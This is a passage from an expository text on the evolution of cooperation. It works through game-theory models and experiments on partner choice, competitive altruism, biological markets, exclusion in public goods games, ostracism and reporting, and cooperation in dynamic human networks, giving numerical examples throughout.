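Once some players are choosy, generous players keep their partners and stingy ones lose theirs. Generosity can then spread, so there are more good partners to find. But if everyone becomes generous, being choosy no longer has any benefit. Players who accept anybody can then become common by chance, which gives stingy players an advantage again. This indirect invasion also occurs in the models with exit.

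McNamara and colleagues found that the level of cooperation at equilibrium depends critically on the amount of variation that mutation and similar processes maintain. A steady supply of bad partners can keep cooperation high because it gives the others a reason to remain choosy. McNamara and Leimar argue more generally, in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, that differences between individuals can change the nature of a game, although biologists often ignore them, assuming they hardly affect the result.

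Cooperation can remain common even when some players are not choosy. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes simulations in which players could take a random partner or prefer one with a good record of helping. About half the population ended up using each approach, and players helped about 88 per cent of the time. Players who choose at random may benefit from the pressure that choosy players put on everyone.

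### Competitive altruism

*Why humans might help strangers* argues that someone who picks a helpful partner does not have to repay the help, because the partnership may be worth more to the helper than what they gave up to provide it. Candidates then have a reason to appear more generous than one another. This is called *competitive altruism*, a term Hammerstein and Noë attribute to Roberts, who wrote about it in 1998.

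A chooser may have trouble interpreting a generous act. The best partner is both able and willing to help, according to *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*. A large gift might come from someone with plenty to spare but only moderate goodwill.

Barclay modelled this competition in 2011, and *Runaway Competition* (Wild and Cojocaru, 2016) corrected and extended his analysis. Each player decides how much help to produce, at its own expense, and directs more of that help to players who are more helpful. A number z sets how strongly players favour more helpful partners. At z = 0 everyone receives the same amount. At z = 1 a player who helps twice as much as another receives twice as much help, and at z = 2 four times as much. Help has diminishing returns. With one choice of constants, receiving an amount r is worth 100r/(50 + r), which never exceeds 100.

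In a large population split into two equal halves, each half adjusts its level of help to increase its own payoff. If both halves keep competing, the help each player gives is 50(√(z + 1) − 1), according to Wild and Cojocaru's formula. Every player gives the same amount, so each receives as much as it gives.

| z | Help given by each player | Net payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7 | 8.6 |
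| 2 | 36.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | −13.3 |

The first row shows the best that a population of equally generous players can do. Above that level, further help harms the giver more than it benefits the recipient, but anyone who gives less than the others loses their attention. When z is above 3, everyone would be better off if nobody helped. Wild and Cojocaru mention the potlatch, a gift-giving feast of First Nations people on the Northwest Coast of North America, as an example of competitive giving that sometimes led to economic collapse.

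Players may also give up. When z is above 1, half of the population can stop helping while the other half gives 20.7. Wild and Cojocaru found that if players can change sides, those who stopped helping eventually disappear and everybody gives 20.7, so the wasteful competition ends. But if every player also provides a little help without reducing its own payoff, the competition becomes the only outcome, sometimes with negative payoffs. The shadowbirds have a similar reason to give up. If four long-tailed birds compete for one nest, each can expect 6/4 − 3 = −1.5, while a short-tailed bird that never found a nest would lose only 1.

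The correction overturned two of Barclay's conclusions. The level of help that competition produces rises with population size but levels off in populations of about 200, whereas Barclay had found that it kept rising. Wild and Cojocaru also show that, unless there is some costless help, at least two helpers have to start at the same time to set off competition in a population where nobody helps, because a lone helper gets nothing back. Barclay had concluded that one helper was enough.

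Competition for partners also rewards only generosity that somebody can see. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* proposes that partner choice reduces some kinds of unseen help. People protect a tree that shades them, even though the tree cannot notice, because they have a stake in its survival. Similarly, a supplier with only one possible customer has a reason to help her stay in business, even through favours she will never hear about. He has less reason to do these favours if he can easily replace her.

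### Outside options and fair terms

Competition can also affect how partners divide what they produce. Suppose two partners can produce 10 units together and have to agree on a split, but either could look for another partner instead. An average deal elsewhere is worth 5 and searching uses up 1, so each refuses anything below 4, and the split must give each between 4 and 6. If searching used up nothing, both would accept only an equal split. If it used up 3, either might have to settle for 2, and a partner with no alternative would accept almost any share.

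Using 5 as the figure seems to assume the fairness that the example should explain. *The evolution of fairness in a biological market* (André and Baumard, 2011) suggests where it could come from. Suppose that one party proposes a split, the other accepts or leaves, and anyone who leaves is equally likely to be the proposer or the responder next time. If proposers usually keep 9 and offer 1, the average deal is worth (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Any other split gives the same average, because the two shares always add up to 10. Leaving is therefore worth 4 after the search cost, so a responder who is offered 1 should leave, and proposers who offer less than 4 lose their partners.

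This works only if people can change roles. A wholesaler cannot easily become a weaver, so if weavers are scarce, she will be on the same side of the market in her next deal and get no better terms. Debove and colleagues later extended the approach to partners of unequal strength and to partners who contribute different amounts. For the second case, suppose a productive worker adds 7 to any joint output and a less productive one adds 3. Two productive workers would make 14 and get 7 each, while two less productive ones would make 6 and get 3 each. If one of each kind work together, they make 10, and when searching is free, only a split of 7 and 3 keeps both from leaving. Many people would also call that split fair, since each worker gets what he contributed.

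But outside options can differ for reasons unrelated to contribution. If one party has better connections, an average deal elsewhere might be worth 7 to that party and 3 to the other. If searching reduces each value by 1, the first will refuse any offer below 6 and the second will accept as little as 2.

Paper wasps, whose subordinate females help raise another female's young, provide some evidence that outside options matter. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* reports that subordinates foraged less for their group when they had more chances to go elsewhere. *Biological markets in cooperative breeders* (Grinsted and Field, 2017) found that wasps' prospects in other nests were as good as in the nest they had chosen, and far better than if they bred alone. Older theories of such groups had assumed that a helper's only alternative to staying was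 to breed alone.

### Not knowing what else is available

The responder in these examples knows what an average deal elsewhere is worth, but a newcomer to a town may have to work this out from the offers she receives. Suppose that in a good town 80 per cent of suppliers offer her 6 and the rest offer 2, while in a poor town the proportions are reversed. She thinks the two kinds of town are equally likely, and each search costs her 1.

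If her first offer is 2, she should conclude that the chance of being in a good town is 20 per cent. The next supplier then has a 32 per cent chance of offering 6, so another search is worth 0.32 × 4 = 1.28, slightly more than it costs. If the second offer is also 2, the chance of a good town falls to about 6 per cent and another search is worth only 0.94, less than it costs, so she should stop and accept 2.

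In a good town, 4 per cent of newcomers will have this bad luck and settle for poor terms, although most suppliers there offer three times as much. In a poor town, most newcomers will pay for a search that they would have skipped if they had known the town was poor. Suppliers who offer 2 benefit when customers believe that every other supplier offers the same, so they have little reason to correct that belief.

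### Too few partners, or too little to do with them

Partner choice also fails when individuals have no alternatives to choose between. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated individuals who gather food together on patches. Each could move to the patch that looked best, based on how many others were there and how much they contributed. Individuals could not adjust their contributions to what their partners gave, so they could respond to a stingy partner only by leaving.

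Each individual did best by contributing 5, but the group did best if everyone contributed 10. Two individuals sharing a patch would get 37.5 each by contributing 5, and 50 each by contributing 10. In the main simulations, two was the ideal number for a patch, and the arrival of a third multiplied everyone's payoff by about 0.6. With 100 individuals, contributions rose above the selfish level only when there were at least 50 patches, enough for everybody to be in a pair. With fewer patches, individuals did better to keep others away than to attract them, because even a newcomer who contributed 10 would reduce the payoff of each member of a pair contributing 5 from 37.5 to about 30.

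Competition for partners can weaken as the number of potential partners grows. With 20 patches, cooperation evolved only if there were more than about 2 individuals and fewer than about 40. It never evolved when the ideal group had three or more members, because one individual then had too little effect on the average contribution to attract anyone. Cooperation also declined when moving reduced an individual's payoff.

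Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that this explains why biologists have found no sign of partner choice in the group hunts of chimpanzees and carnivores. Humans can get food in many more ways, so they have more opportunities to choose among. The simulations show only that such an effect is possible, because they represent intelligence only by the number of patches.

### When only one side can exploit

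In many relationships one party can exploit the other, who can only leave. Johnstone and Bshary based the model in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* loosely on cleaner fish, which eat parasites off client fish but can also bite their healthy tissue. Without biting, both sides gain from a visit, quickly at first and then more slowly as the parasites run out. Biting harms the client for as long as the visit lasts, and the cleaner gains c for every unit of harm.

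The client does best to leave once her rate of gain from the visit falls below her overall average, which includes time spent searching. Suppose each side has gained 1 − e^(−t) after time t, and her overall average is 0.2. If the cleaner does not bite, she should stay for 1.6 units of time. If it bites at a rate of 0.2, she should leave after 0.9, although she is still gaining from the visit. If she had no other cleaner, she would stay until 1.6 despite the biting.

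The client's early departure can deter the cleaner from biting if finding another client takes long enough. If c is 0.5, the cleaner gets 0.80 from a visit without biting and 0.69 from the shorter visit with biting. If it finds its next client after one unit of time, it gets 0.36 per unit of time by biting and 0.31 by not biting, so it does better to bite. If finding a client takes ten units, it gets 0.063 by biting and 0.069 by not biting, so it does better not to bite.

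Johnstone and Bshary solve the model for both sides at once. When clients are plentiful and cleaners rare, clients tolerate more biting because another cleaner is hard to find, and cleaners bite more because another client is easy to find. As clients become scarcer, they grow less tolerant, yet visits become longer because the cleaners treat them better. If clients are scarce enough and c is low enough, cleaners stop biting altogether. Exploitation changes gradually with the ratio of clients to cleaners, whereas the quality of goods in Noë and Hammerstein's model jumps from low to high. The client also needs no advance information about a cleaner, because she can decide to leave based on what has happened to her so far.

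When cleaners are rare, a client's leaving gives the cleaner no reason to treat the next one better, because the cleaner quickly finds another client. It may even bite when the bite itself gains it nothing, to drive away a client whose parasites are running out and make room for one with more.

All this assumes that clients can leave at will. A cleaner bites more if it can pursue them or otherwise prolong the visit. Beyond a certain degree of control, clients lose more from the relationship than they gain, and it becomes parasitism. That threshold is lower when clients are plentiful or biting is more rewarding. With still more control, nothing in the model limits the exploitation.

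### Monopoly

A monopolist's customers have nobody else to choose, so they will refuse only terms that are worse than going without. The single shadowbird was a monopolist, and the short tail she gave the snake still left it better off than having no bird. If a customer would get 0 by going without, the monopolist can keep nearly all of the 10 they produce together.

If a cloth seller already sells to everybody, he cannot replace a customer who leaves, so her departure would hurt him. But she needs the cloth, so her threat to go without it is hard to believe. When neither party can go elsewhere, they are in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, and retaliation is the remaining deterrent to cheating.

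Traders can sometimes create the scarcity that favours them. Some ants protect sap-sucking insects in exchange for a sugary liquid, and Noë and Hammerstein report that the ants may suppress the growth of the insects' wings, which would keep more insects nearby to compete for protection. Suppliers can also benefit if they stop competing with each other. If the two shadowbirds could rely on each other to grow short tails, each would have an expected payoff of 2 instead of 0, and the snake would be no better off than with one bird.

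Customers can also act together. If every wholesaler refuses to buy from the monopolist, and none gives in, he has no alternative either and may have to offer better terms.

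## Models of excluding a defector from a group

When a wholesaler leaves a supplier who cheats her, the supplier loses her orders. A free-rider in a group loses much less when one cooperator leaves, because the others still contribute.

The usual model for this is the *public goods game*, a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Each member of a group of n contributes either c or nothing to a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, which is smaller than n, and all the members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Suppose five wholesalers buy cloth together, and every 1 that a member contributes saves the group 3. Her own share of that saving is 0.6, so contributing leaves her 0.4 worse off whatever the others do. But each member gains 2 if all five contribute 1, and gains nothing if nobody contributes.

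If one of the five free-rides, the pot is worth 12 and each share is 2.4. The four contributors net 1.4 each, and the free-rider keeps the full 2.4. If one contributor leaves, the free-rider still gets 2.25. He gets 2 after a second leaves and 1.5 after a third. He gets nothing only when the last contributor leaves, which ends the group. The contributors can therefore stop him only by excluding him or by dissolving the group.

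### Staying out of the group

*Volunteering as Red Queen mechanism for co-operation in public goods games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) studies games in which players can decline to take part. Anyone who abstains gets a fixed payoff, which is higher than the payoff from being in a group of free-riders but lower than the payoff from being in a group of contributors.

The population then goes through a cycle. When most players contribute, free-riders earn the most and become more common. When most players free-ride, groups produce almost nothing, so abstaining becomes the best choice. Once most players abstain, the few who still take part are in small groups, where contributing is worthwhile again. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an online guide to the model, places the turning point where the typical group becomes smaller than r. If r is 3, a contribution of 1 in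 a group of two returns 1.5 to the contributor. With the same r and invitations going to five players at a time, contributors start to earn more than free-riders once about 46 per cent of the population abstains. Groups then grow, and free-riding becomes attractive again.

The cycle continues indefinitely only if r is above 2. Below that, according to EvoLudo, the population keeps returning to a state in which everyone abstains. The option to abstain prevents permanent free-riding, but even in an endless cycle, players earn on average no more than they would alone. This is because a strategy in this kind of model spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Abstainers are as common at the end of a cycle as at the beginning, so the average payoff over the cycle must equal what abstainers get.

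### Leaving a group that plays repeatedly

Groups can also shrink during a series of rounds. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Wardil and Amaral, 2018) models groups whose players drop out at random and never return. While in the group, each player either always contributes or always free-rides. Contributors do badly at first and better once the group is smaller than r. By the paper's approximate formula, selection favours contributors when r is above about 4.2 if groups of ten from a population of 100 play for at most ten rounds and each player has a 77 per cent chance of staying for another round. If nobody leaves, r has to be above 11. Since departures don't depend on behaviour, the benefit to contributors comes entirely from the smaller groups.

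Leaving works better as a response to free-riding if players can come back. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, let players decide before every round whether to contribute, free-ride or stay out, depending on what the group did in the previous round. In simulations with groups of three, cooperation reached about 94 per cent. Three similar kinds of strategy were dominant more than 96 per cent of the time. Players using any of the three respond to a defection by free-riding for one round and staying out for one round, in either order, and then contributing again.

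A case with five players and r = 1.5 shows why the extra round is useful. Everyone earns 0.5 per round when all contribute, and a player who free-rides once gains an additional 0.7. If the others respond with a single round in which nobody contributes, he loses 0.5, which is not enough to deter him. If the group also stays out for a round, and each player gets 0.2 alone, he loses another 0.3, and free-riding is no longer worthwhile. In effect, the group dissolves for a round and then forms again. All its members suffer the same loss as the offender, and the threat is weaker if players earn more outside the group. If they got 0.4 for staying out, free-riding would be worthwhile again.

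Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated 100 players who all knew how often each of the others had contributed. When players could only use this information to decide whether to join a group, cooperation never evolved, because free-riders wanted to join and nothing prevented them. When members could reject candidates, cooperation evolved if a candidate needed everyone's approval, but not if one member's approval was enough.

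### Exclusion that pays for itself

Rejecting a candidate is free in that model, but in Sasaki and Uchida's (2013) *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, excluders contribute to the pot and also bear a cost for each free-rider they shut out. In the group of five with one free-rider, excluding him leaves four people to share the pot of 12, which raises each contributor's payoff from 1.4 to 2. An excluder therefore comes out ahead if the exclusion costs her less than 0.6. If she fined him instead, she would bear the cost of imposing the fine and he would still take his share of the pot.

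Unlike punishers, excluders can therefore spread even when almost everyone free-rides. A lone punisher in a group with four free-riders loses 0.4 by contributing and must also pay for four fines. A lone excluder shuts out all four and keeps the 3 that her contribution produced. Subtracting her contribution leaves her 2 to cover four exclusions, so she does better than the free-riders if each exclusion costs less than 0.5.

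Exclusion also eases the problem of who pays to punish. The three other contributors in the example get 2 without excluding anyone, so within any single group they earn more than the excluder. But groups with no excluder are stuck with their free-riders. If a share z of the population are excluders, the chance that none of the other three contributors is one is (1 − z)³. Being an excluder is therefore worthwhile on average if

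0.6 × (1 − z)³ > the cost of excluding one free-rider.

At a cost of 0.1, this holds until excluders make up about 45 per cent of the population. Sasaki and Uchida found that the population stays near this point if free-riders appear occasionally. Free-riders do worse than contributors once about 4.5 per cent of the population are excluders, so there are far more excluders than are needed to put free-riders at a disadvantage. With costly punishment, each appearance of free-riders leaves punishers with lower payoffs than other contributors, until too few punishers remain to stop free-riders from taking over. In *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017), exclusion always did better than the corresponding form of punishment when the two competed directly.

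The excluder gains less in larger groups. The 0.6 in the example is r/n, the amount a single free-rider takes from each contributor for every 1 contributed. In a group of ten it would be 0.3, and in a group of 100 only 0.03, so an excluder would bear almost the whole cost for other people's benefit. A lone excluder among free-riders must also be able to exclude several at once. If each exclusion costs 0.1, she has to remove at least three of the four to come out ahead.

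The gain from exclusion also depends on the free-rider's share going to the others. If five shopkeepers pay for street lighting, they cannot keep the light from a sixth who did not pay, and they would have no more light themselves if they could. For goods like this, exclusion is at best another form of punishment, and the group again faces the problem of who will take on the burden of punishing.

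Exclusion also depends on detecting free-riders. Sasaki and Uchida assume that checking who contributed reduces excluders' payoffs little or not at all. If monitoring reduces their payoffs even when nobody is free-riding, excluders earn less than other contributors and disappear. In a repeated game, excluders may also have to watch a round or more before they know whom to expel. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) reports that when excluders can expel free-riders at the earliest stage, the population cycles among contributors, free-riders and excluders.

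### Expelling a member the group would miss

In the public goods game, contributors earn 2 each whether there are four of them or five, so they don't need to keep a free-rider. But many groups benefit their members more when they are larger. In such a group, a free-rider can argue that expelling him would hurt everyone and that he might contribute later.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, give this argument to Uurguu, a member of an imaginary tribe that hunts large game. The more people hunt, the more meat there is per person. Uurguu stays home one day and tells the others that they will all eat better if they forgive him, but to his astonishment they expel him at once.

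Hirshleifer and Rasmusen explain this with a game that lasts a known number of rounds. Before each round, any member can expel any other for that round with a single vote. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, selfish players who know which round is the last never cooperate. Nobody cooperates in the last round, so nobody can threaten to withhold cooperation then as punishment for defection in the round before, and so on back to the first round. But if nobody is going to hunt in the last round, the group loses nothing by being one member short, so the threat to expel a defector from that round is credible.

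Suppose ten hunters earn 8 each when they all hunt. Someone who stays home while the other nine hunt gets 9, and an outcast loses 4 per round. In a two-round game, a member who stays home in the first round gets 9 − 4 = 5, because the others expel him for the second. If he hunts in the first round, he gets 8 + 0 = 8.

In a longer game, expelling someone before the last round does hurt the group. The nine remaining hunters might earn 7 each instead of 8. They still vote to expel the offender because the rule also requires them to expel anyone who fails to vote against him. Withholding a vote would not save him anyway, since one vote from anyone else is enough to expel him.

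This equilibrium is fragile. In the last round, members are indifferent about expelling an offender, so any direct cost, such as feeding a prisoner, would be enough to stop them. Cooperation would then unravel backward from the last round. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add "a little morality", a slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers, so that members prefer to expel them. This also eliminates the other equilibrium, in which everyone free-rides and nobody expels anyone. Altruism could have the opposite effect, because an altruist might be unwilling to expel an offender.

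The same threat can enforce harmful customs. In another of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six players earn 100 each in a round if they behave sensibly and 25 each if they follow a bad custom, so they could earn 200 each over two rounds. But if the group expels anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, a lone dissenter gets 40 and then loses 150. Everyone therefore follows the custom in the first round, behaves sensibly in the second, and ends up with 125. One custom they have in mind is refusing to hire Black workers.

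Their explanation applies only to groups whose members prefer being in the group to being outside even when nobody cooperates, and where a larger group is no better off than a smaller one if everyone free-rides. A cartel usually cannot expel a member who cuts prices. If it could, the remaining sellers would gain from having one fewer rival, so they might expel members who had done nothing wrong.

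### Why a victim may not report

Uurguu's tribe could see that he had stayed home, but most market deals are private, so an offender's next partner learns about an offence only if somebody tells her. Ali and Miller (2016) asked in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* whether the victim has any reason to tell her.

In the main example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs that meet at random times. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of a costs the person who makes it a² and gives the partner a + a². If both make the same effort, each nets a. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gets a + a², which is a² more than by working. Greater effort therefore makes the partnership more valuable, but the temptation to shirk grows proportionally faster.

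Suppose that the future of each partnership is worth four times as much to a partner as one meeting, after allowing for the wait. If Ann shirks on Bob when the agreed effort is a, and only Bob stops working with her, she gains a² and loses 4a, so she can be trusted with any effort up to 4. If Carol always found out and stopped working with her too, Ann would lose 8a, and the partners could sustain an effort of 8. But Ann may meet Carol before Bob does and shirk on her as well. With this possibility included, the highest sustainable effort is about 5.2, assuming that Bob always reports what happened.

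But Bob may prefer to say nothing. Suppose Ann has shirked on him and he now meets Carol. If he tells her, they both stop working with Ann permanently. Each then has only one partner to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 4. Bob gets 4 today and expects another 16 from their future meetings, 20 in all. If he keeps quiet, Carol believes nothing has changed and makes an effort of 5.2. Bob can then get about 32.6 today by shirking, which is more than 20 even if Carol never works with him again.

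Bob is willing to punish Ann. Before she cheated him, he would have lost both Ann and Carol as partners by cheating Carol. Now that Ann is gone for good, he would lose only Carol, and Carol doesn't know this. So Bob cheats Carol, whom his report about Ann should have protected.

This temptation exists whenever Carol's effort is above 4. Permanent ostracism therefore supports no more cooperation than Bob and Ann could manage without Carol. Ali and Miller prove this for groups of any size. They consider a player whom everyone except his current partner has cheated since he and that partner last met. If he tells her, the two of them can sustain only what a pair could manage alone. If she expects more than that, he does better to hide it and shirk. She cannot tell whether the others have cheated him, so she can never safely make more effort than she would if they were the only two players.

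The result still holds if some pairs meet more often than others, or if players have extra opportunities to talk. Rewarding informants does not let a player earn more from a partnership than the most that the pair could arrange for that player on its own. But permanent ostracism does work if everyone knows when each pair has met and players have evidence of what happened, because Bob's silence about a meeting with Ann would then give him away.

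### How readmission helps

Letting offenders back in also gives victims a reason to report. If Bob expects Ann to return, he again has more than one partnership to lose. If he cheated Carol, he would become an offender himself and might still be excluded when Ann came back. Carol can therefore trust him with more effort than a pair could sustain.

In the scheme that Ali and Miller construct, each offender returns after a random delay, independently of the others. If all offenders returned at the same moment, the scheme would be no better than leaving each pair to itself, because Bob would not risk missing Ann's return. Readmission also makes exclusion a weaker threat to Ann in the first place, so it helps only if the gain in honest reporting is large enough. Ali and Miller prove that it is when the future of a partnership, measured in meetings as before, is worth more than

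1/(2(n − 3)).

With four players, the future has to be worth more than half a meeting, and with 13 players more than a twentieth. For groups of three, which the formula does not cover, the paper describes another scheme, in which an offender earns forgiveness by working while the innocent partner shirks.

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, the tribe also readmits offenders after one round, but permanent expulsion or even execution would work equally well, because everyone can see what everyone else has done. Readmission becomes essential only when the group depends on its members to report offences.

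### Information and false reports

Hauert and colleagues stress that abstaining works under full anonymity, whereas punishment requires players to trace and identify defectors. Exclusion also requires players to identify defectors. In Liu and Chen's *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), an organiser tries to invite only contributors back after the first round, but recognises each contributor with only a limited probability. With five players and r = 3, their formula implies that full cooperation is stable if this probability is above about 65 per cent when groups play an average of six rounds, or above 75 per cent when they play an average of two. Cooperation can survive more mistakes in a longer game because a free-rider who loses his place misses more rounds.

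Ali and Miller allow players to hide what happened but not to invent anything. They point out that letting players lie would not make permanent ostracism work, since it would only give them more ways to cheat. Lies would also undermine readmission. In their scheme, only an offender's first victim spreads the news, so the offender has to show later victims that somebody else came first. If he could invent an earlier victim, the real first victim would keep quiet and nobody else would hear of the offence. And if players could prove only that they had met, two partners would both claim to have worked honestly, because both benefit from keeping other players' trust.

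Ali and Miller deliberately leave aside cases in which the two sides tell conflicting stories, so their model does not cover false accusations against an innocent player. Wrongful exclusions could be common even when reports are fairly accurate. Suppose a group of 20 includes two free-riders, and reports about each member are right nine times out of ten. A group that acts on these reports will exclude, on average, 1.8 free-riders and 1.8 contributors, so half of those excluded will have done nothing wrong. Nakamaru and Yokoyama's most successful rule would be especially vulnerable if reputations could be wrong, because it lets a single misinformed member keep out a good candidate.

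The rest of the group may have little reason to check whether an accusation is true. If five contributors expel one member by mistake, the remaining four still earn 2 each, and only the outcast is worse off. Hunters would lose some meat by expelling an innocent member, so they have more reason to find out the truth. But under Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's rule, someone who refuses to vote against an offender is expelled next. If most of the tribe believed a false accusation, a member who knew it was false would have to choose between voting for the expulsion and being expelled too.

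When the wholesaler leaves a good supplier because of a misunderstanding, the supplier loses one customer and can look for another. If all the wholesalers believe her complaint, he loses all his current and potential customers. Readmission limits that loss even if nobody discovers that the complaint was false.

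## Laboratory experiments with people

The models show the effects of leaving when players follow certain rules, but not whether people follow those rules. Experimenters can test this by letting some volunteers change partners while others must keep theirs. When people can't change partners, cooperation usually declines. *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) reports that 50 to 60 per cent of players typically cooperate at the start of a repeated game with a fixed number of rounds, but only about 10 per cent do in the last few rounds. The usual explanation is that up to half of all people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do and gradually stop cooperating when they are stuck with free-riders.

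### Changing partners in a network

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, had 785 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in 40 groups of about 20. Each group formed a network in which players dealt only with those they were tied to. In some networks the ties never changed, in others the experimenters shuffled them at random, and in the rest the players could change them, either occasionally or often. Rand and colleagues found that cooperation stayed high when players could change ties often, because they tended to drop defectors and connect with cooperators. The shuffled networks were a useful control because they separate the effect of choosing a partner from the effect of merely getting a new one.

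According to Wang and colleagues, however, players could make or break ties only with people the experimenters picked at random, and could not refuse a new tie that someone else proposed. A defector who lost one partner could therefore gain another without that person's consent. The increase in cooperation was fairly small, and at the slower rate of change it was not significant. Another 2011 experiment, by Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, found a significant increase at a similar rate. The conflicting results left open whether changing partners helps only above some critical rate, as several theorists had predicted.

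To settle this, Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of rates. They recruited players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had groups of 24 play 12 rounds. Each player started with five partners and chose each round whether to cooperate or defect with all of them. Either player could cut a tie, but both had to agree to form a new one. Players could see what everyone in the group had done over the previous five rounds. Depending on the condition, they could change as few as one tie in the whole game or as many as five after every round.

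When players could change partners after every round or every third round, between 80 and 100 per cent of them cooperated for most of the game. In the last rounds, cooperation fell to the level seen in networks with fixed ties. Three changes per player per game were enough to increase cooperation significantly. Each further change helped less, and there was no sign of a critical rate of partner change. Wang and colleagues attribute the large effect to players' freedom to choose and refuse partners.

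Average earnings rose severalfold, but this exaggerates the benefit of better behaviour because players also kept adding partners. A cooperator earned 4 points per round from each cooperative partner, so going from five such partners to 20 raised earnings from 20 points to 80 without anyone becoming more cooperative.

The main weakness is that only 108 people took part in the 94 games. Each played about 21 times on average, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn that cooperation worked in this setting. Wang and colleagues adjusted for individual differences and experience in their analysis, but we cannot infer from this how a group of 24 beginners would have behaved.

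*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* used a much larger sample, 1,529 people in 90 networks. Cooperation was highest when ties could change at an intermediate rate, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that more change was always at least slightly better. Players in the larger study who had many chances to add partners soon had ties to nearly everyone, including defectors, which suggests how too much freedom could do harm.

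### Why cooperators kept defectors as partners

Players rarely left a partner, which casts doubt on the threat of exit as the explanation for the improvement. Only 10 per cent of the changes they made were cuts. When they could change partners after every round, cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of the ties that defectors proposed to them and rarely cut those ties afterwards. Cooperators still ended up with one another more often than chance would predict, mostly because they turned some defectors down and defectors seldom approached them. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a tie to another defector as to a cooperator.

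Wang and colleagues explain the shortage of cuts by the payoffs, and they tested the explanation by changing two of the four numbers.

| Points per round from one tie | Original game | Modified game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator tied to a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator tied to a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector tied to a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Defector tied to a defector | 1 | −1 |

In the original game, a player who used a change to cut a defector saved 1 point per round, while one who used it to add a cooperator gained 4. Defectors had no reason to cut anyone, since even another defector was worth a point to them. Everyone therefore added partners as fast as possible and tolerated the occasional defector.

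This does not explain all of the behavior. In the games with the most changes, nearly everybody was tied to everybody else by the fourth round, so players had hardly any cooperators left to add and no longer gave up a better option by cutting a tie. Yet cooperators who encountered a few defectors still kept their ties to them and started defecting themselves.

A player with 20 partners, two of whom defect, earns 18 × 4 − 2 = 70 points in the next round if she keeps cooperating with all of them. She earns 72 if she cuts ties with the two defectors, and 18 × 7 + 2 = 128 if she defects. Retaliation therefore earned far more points than leaving, at least until the others responded. But a player could not defect against some partners and cooperate with the rest, so retaliation also harmed the 18 cooperators, whom leaving would have spared. Some of them then defected in turn, and Wang and colleagues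 report that cooperation could collapse in a cascade.

In the modified game, cutting a tie to a defector saved 5 points, while adding a cooperator gained 4, and defectors lost points when they dealt with one another. Cuts rose to 22 per cent of all changes. In seven of the nine games with changeable ties, more than 90 per cent of players cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. The heavier loss from meeting a defector might instead have made people defect first to protect themselves. Being able to change all 23 possible ties after every round worked no better than being able to change five. Only 12 games used the modified payoffs, so the evidence is thinner than for the original ones.

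A wholesaler may therefore stay with a supplier who cheats her because she has better uses for her time, not mainly out of loyalty or fear. If the supplier reduces her profits only slightly, she may gain more by spending an afternoon finding another good supplier than by closing the bad one's account. The bad supplier then keeps her business and has no reason to improve.

Defection can spread in these networks even when partners are free to leave. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* that where ties changed easily, selfishness was still contagious, but people's willingness to cooperate did not depend on how many of their neighbours cooperated. They suggest that somebody surrounded by defectors may start cooperating to attract better partners. They think selfishness spreads because cooperators retaliate even at their own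 expense.

Wang and colleagues contrast cutting a tie, which each player in a network can do alone, with ostracism, which requires the group to coordinate. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) and Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) had each studied ostracism in a public goods experiment. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people who are free to choose partners may not need explicit punishments or rewards. Their experiment had no condition in which players could fine one another, so it did not test this directly.

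### What the next partner knows

Wang and colleagues showed every player what all the others had recently done, so a defector could not escape his record by changing partners. Most of the models of exit instead assume that new partners know nothing about a player's past. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* compares the two situations in an experiment with 2,675 people. Some played in networks with fixed ties. Others could change their ties and, depending on the condition, knew the records of everybody, only of their partners' partners, or of nobody they had not dealt with. Knowing the records of partners' partners is like getting a referral from a supplier's existing customer.

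People used the records when they could see them. But *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports that the level of cooperation depended only on whether ties could change, and that additional conditions confirmed reputation had no effect on it. This fits the models in which leaving sustains cooperation among strangers. Records can still help the person who consults them avoid a defector, but somebody else then has to meet that defector.

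*Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* states the opposite conclusion in its title, and the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes experiments in which players who chose partners by reputation sorted themselves strongly and kept cooperating. The two results are compatible if reputation can support cooperation without being necessary for it. *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information about partners can hurt cooperation in networks where ties change.

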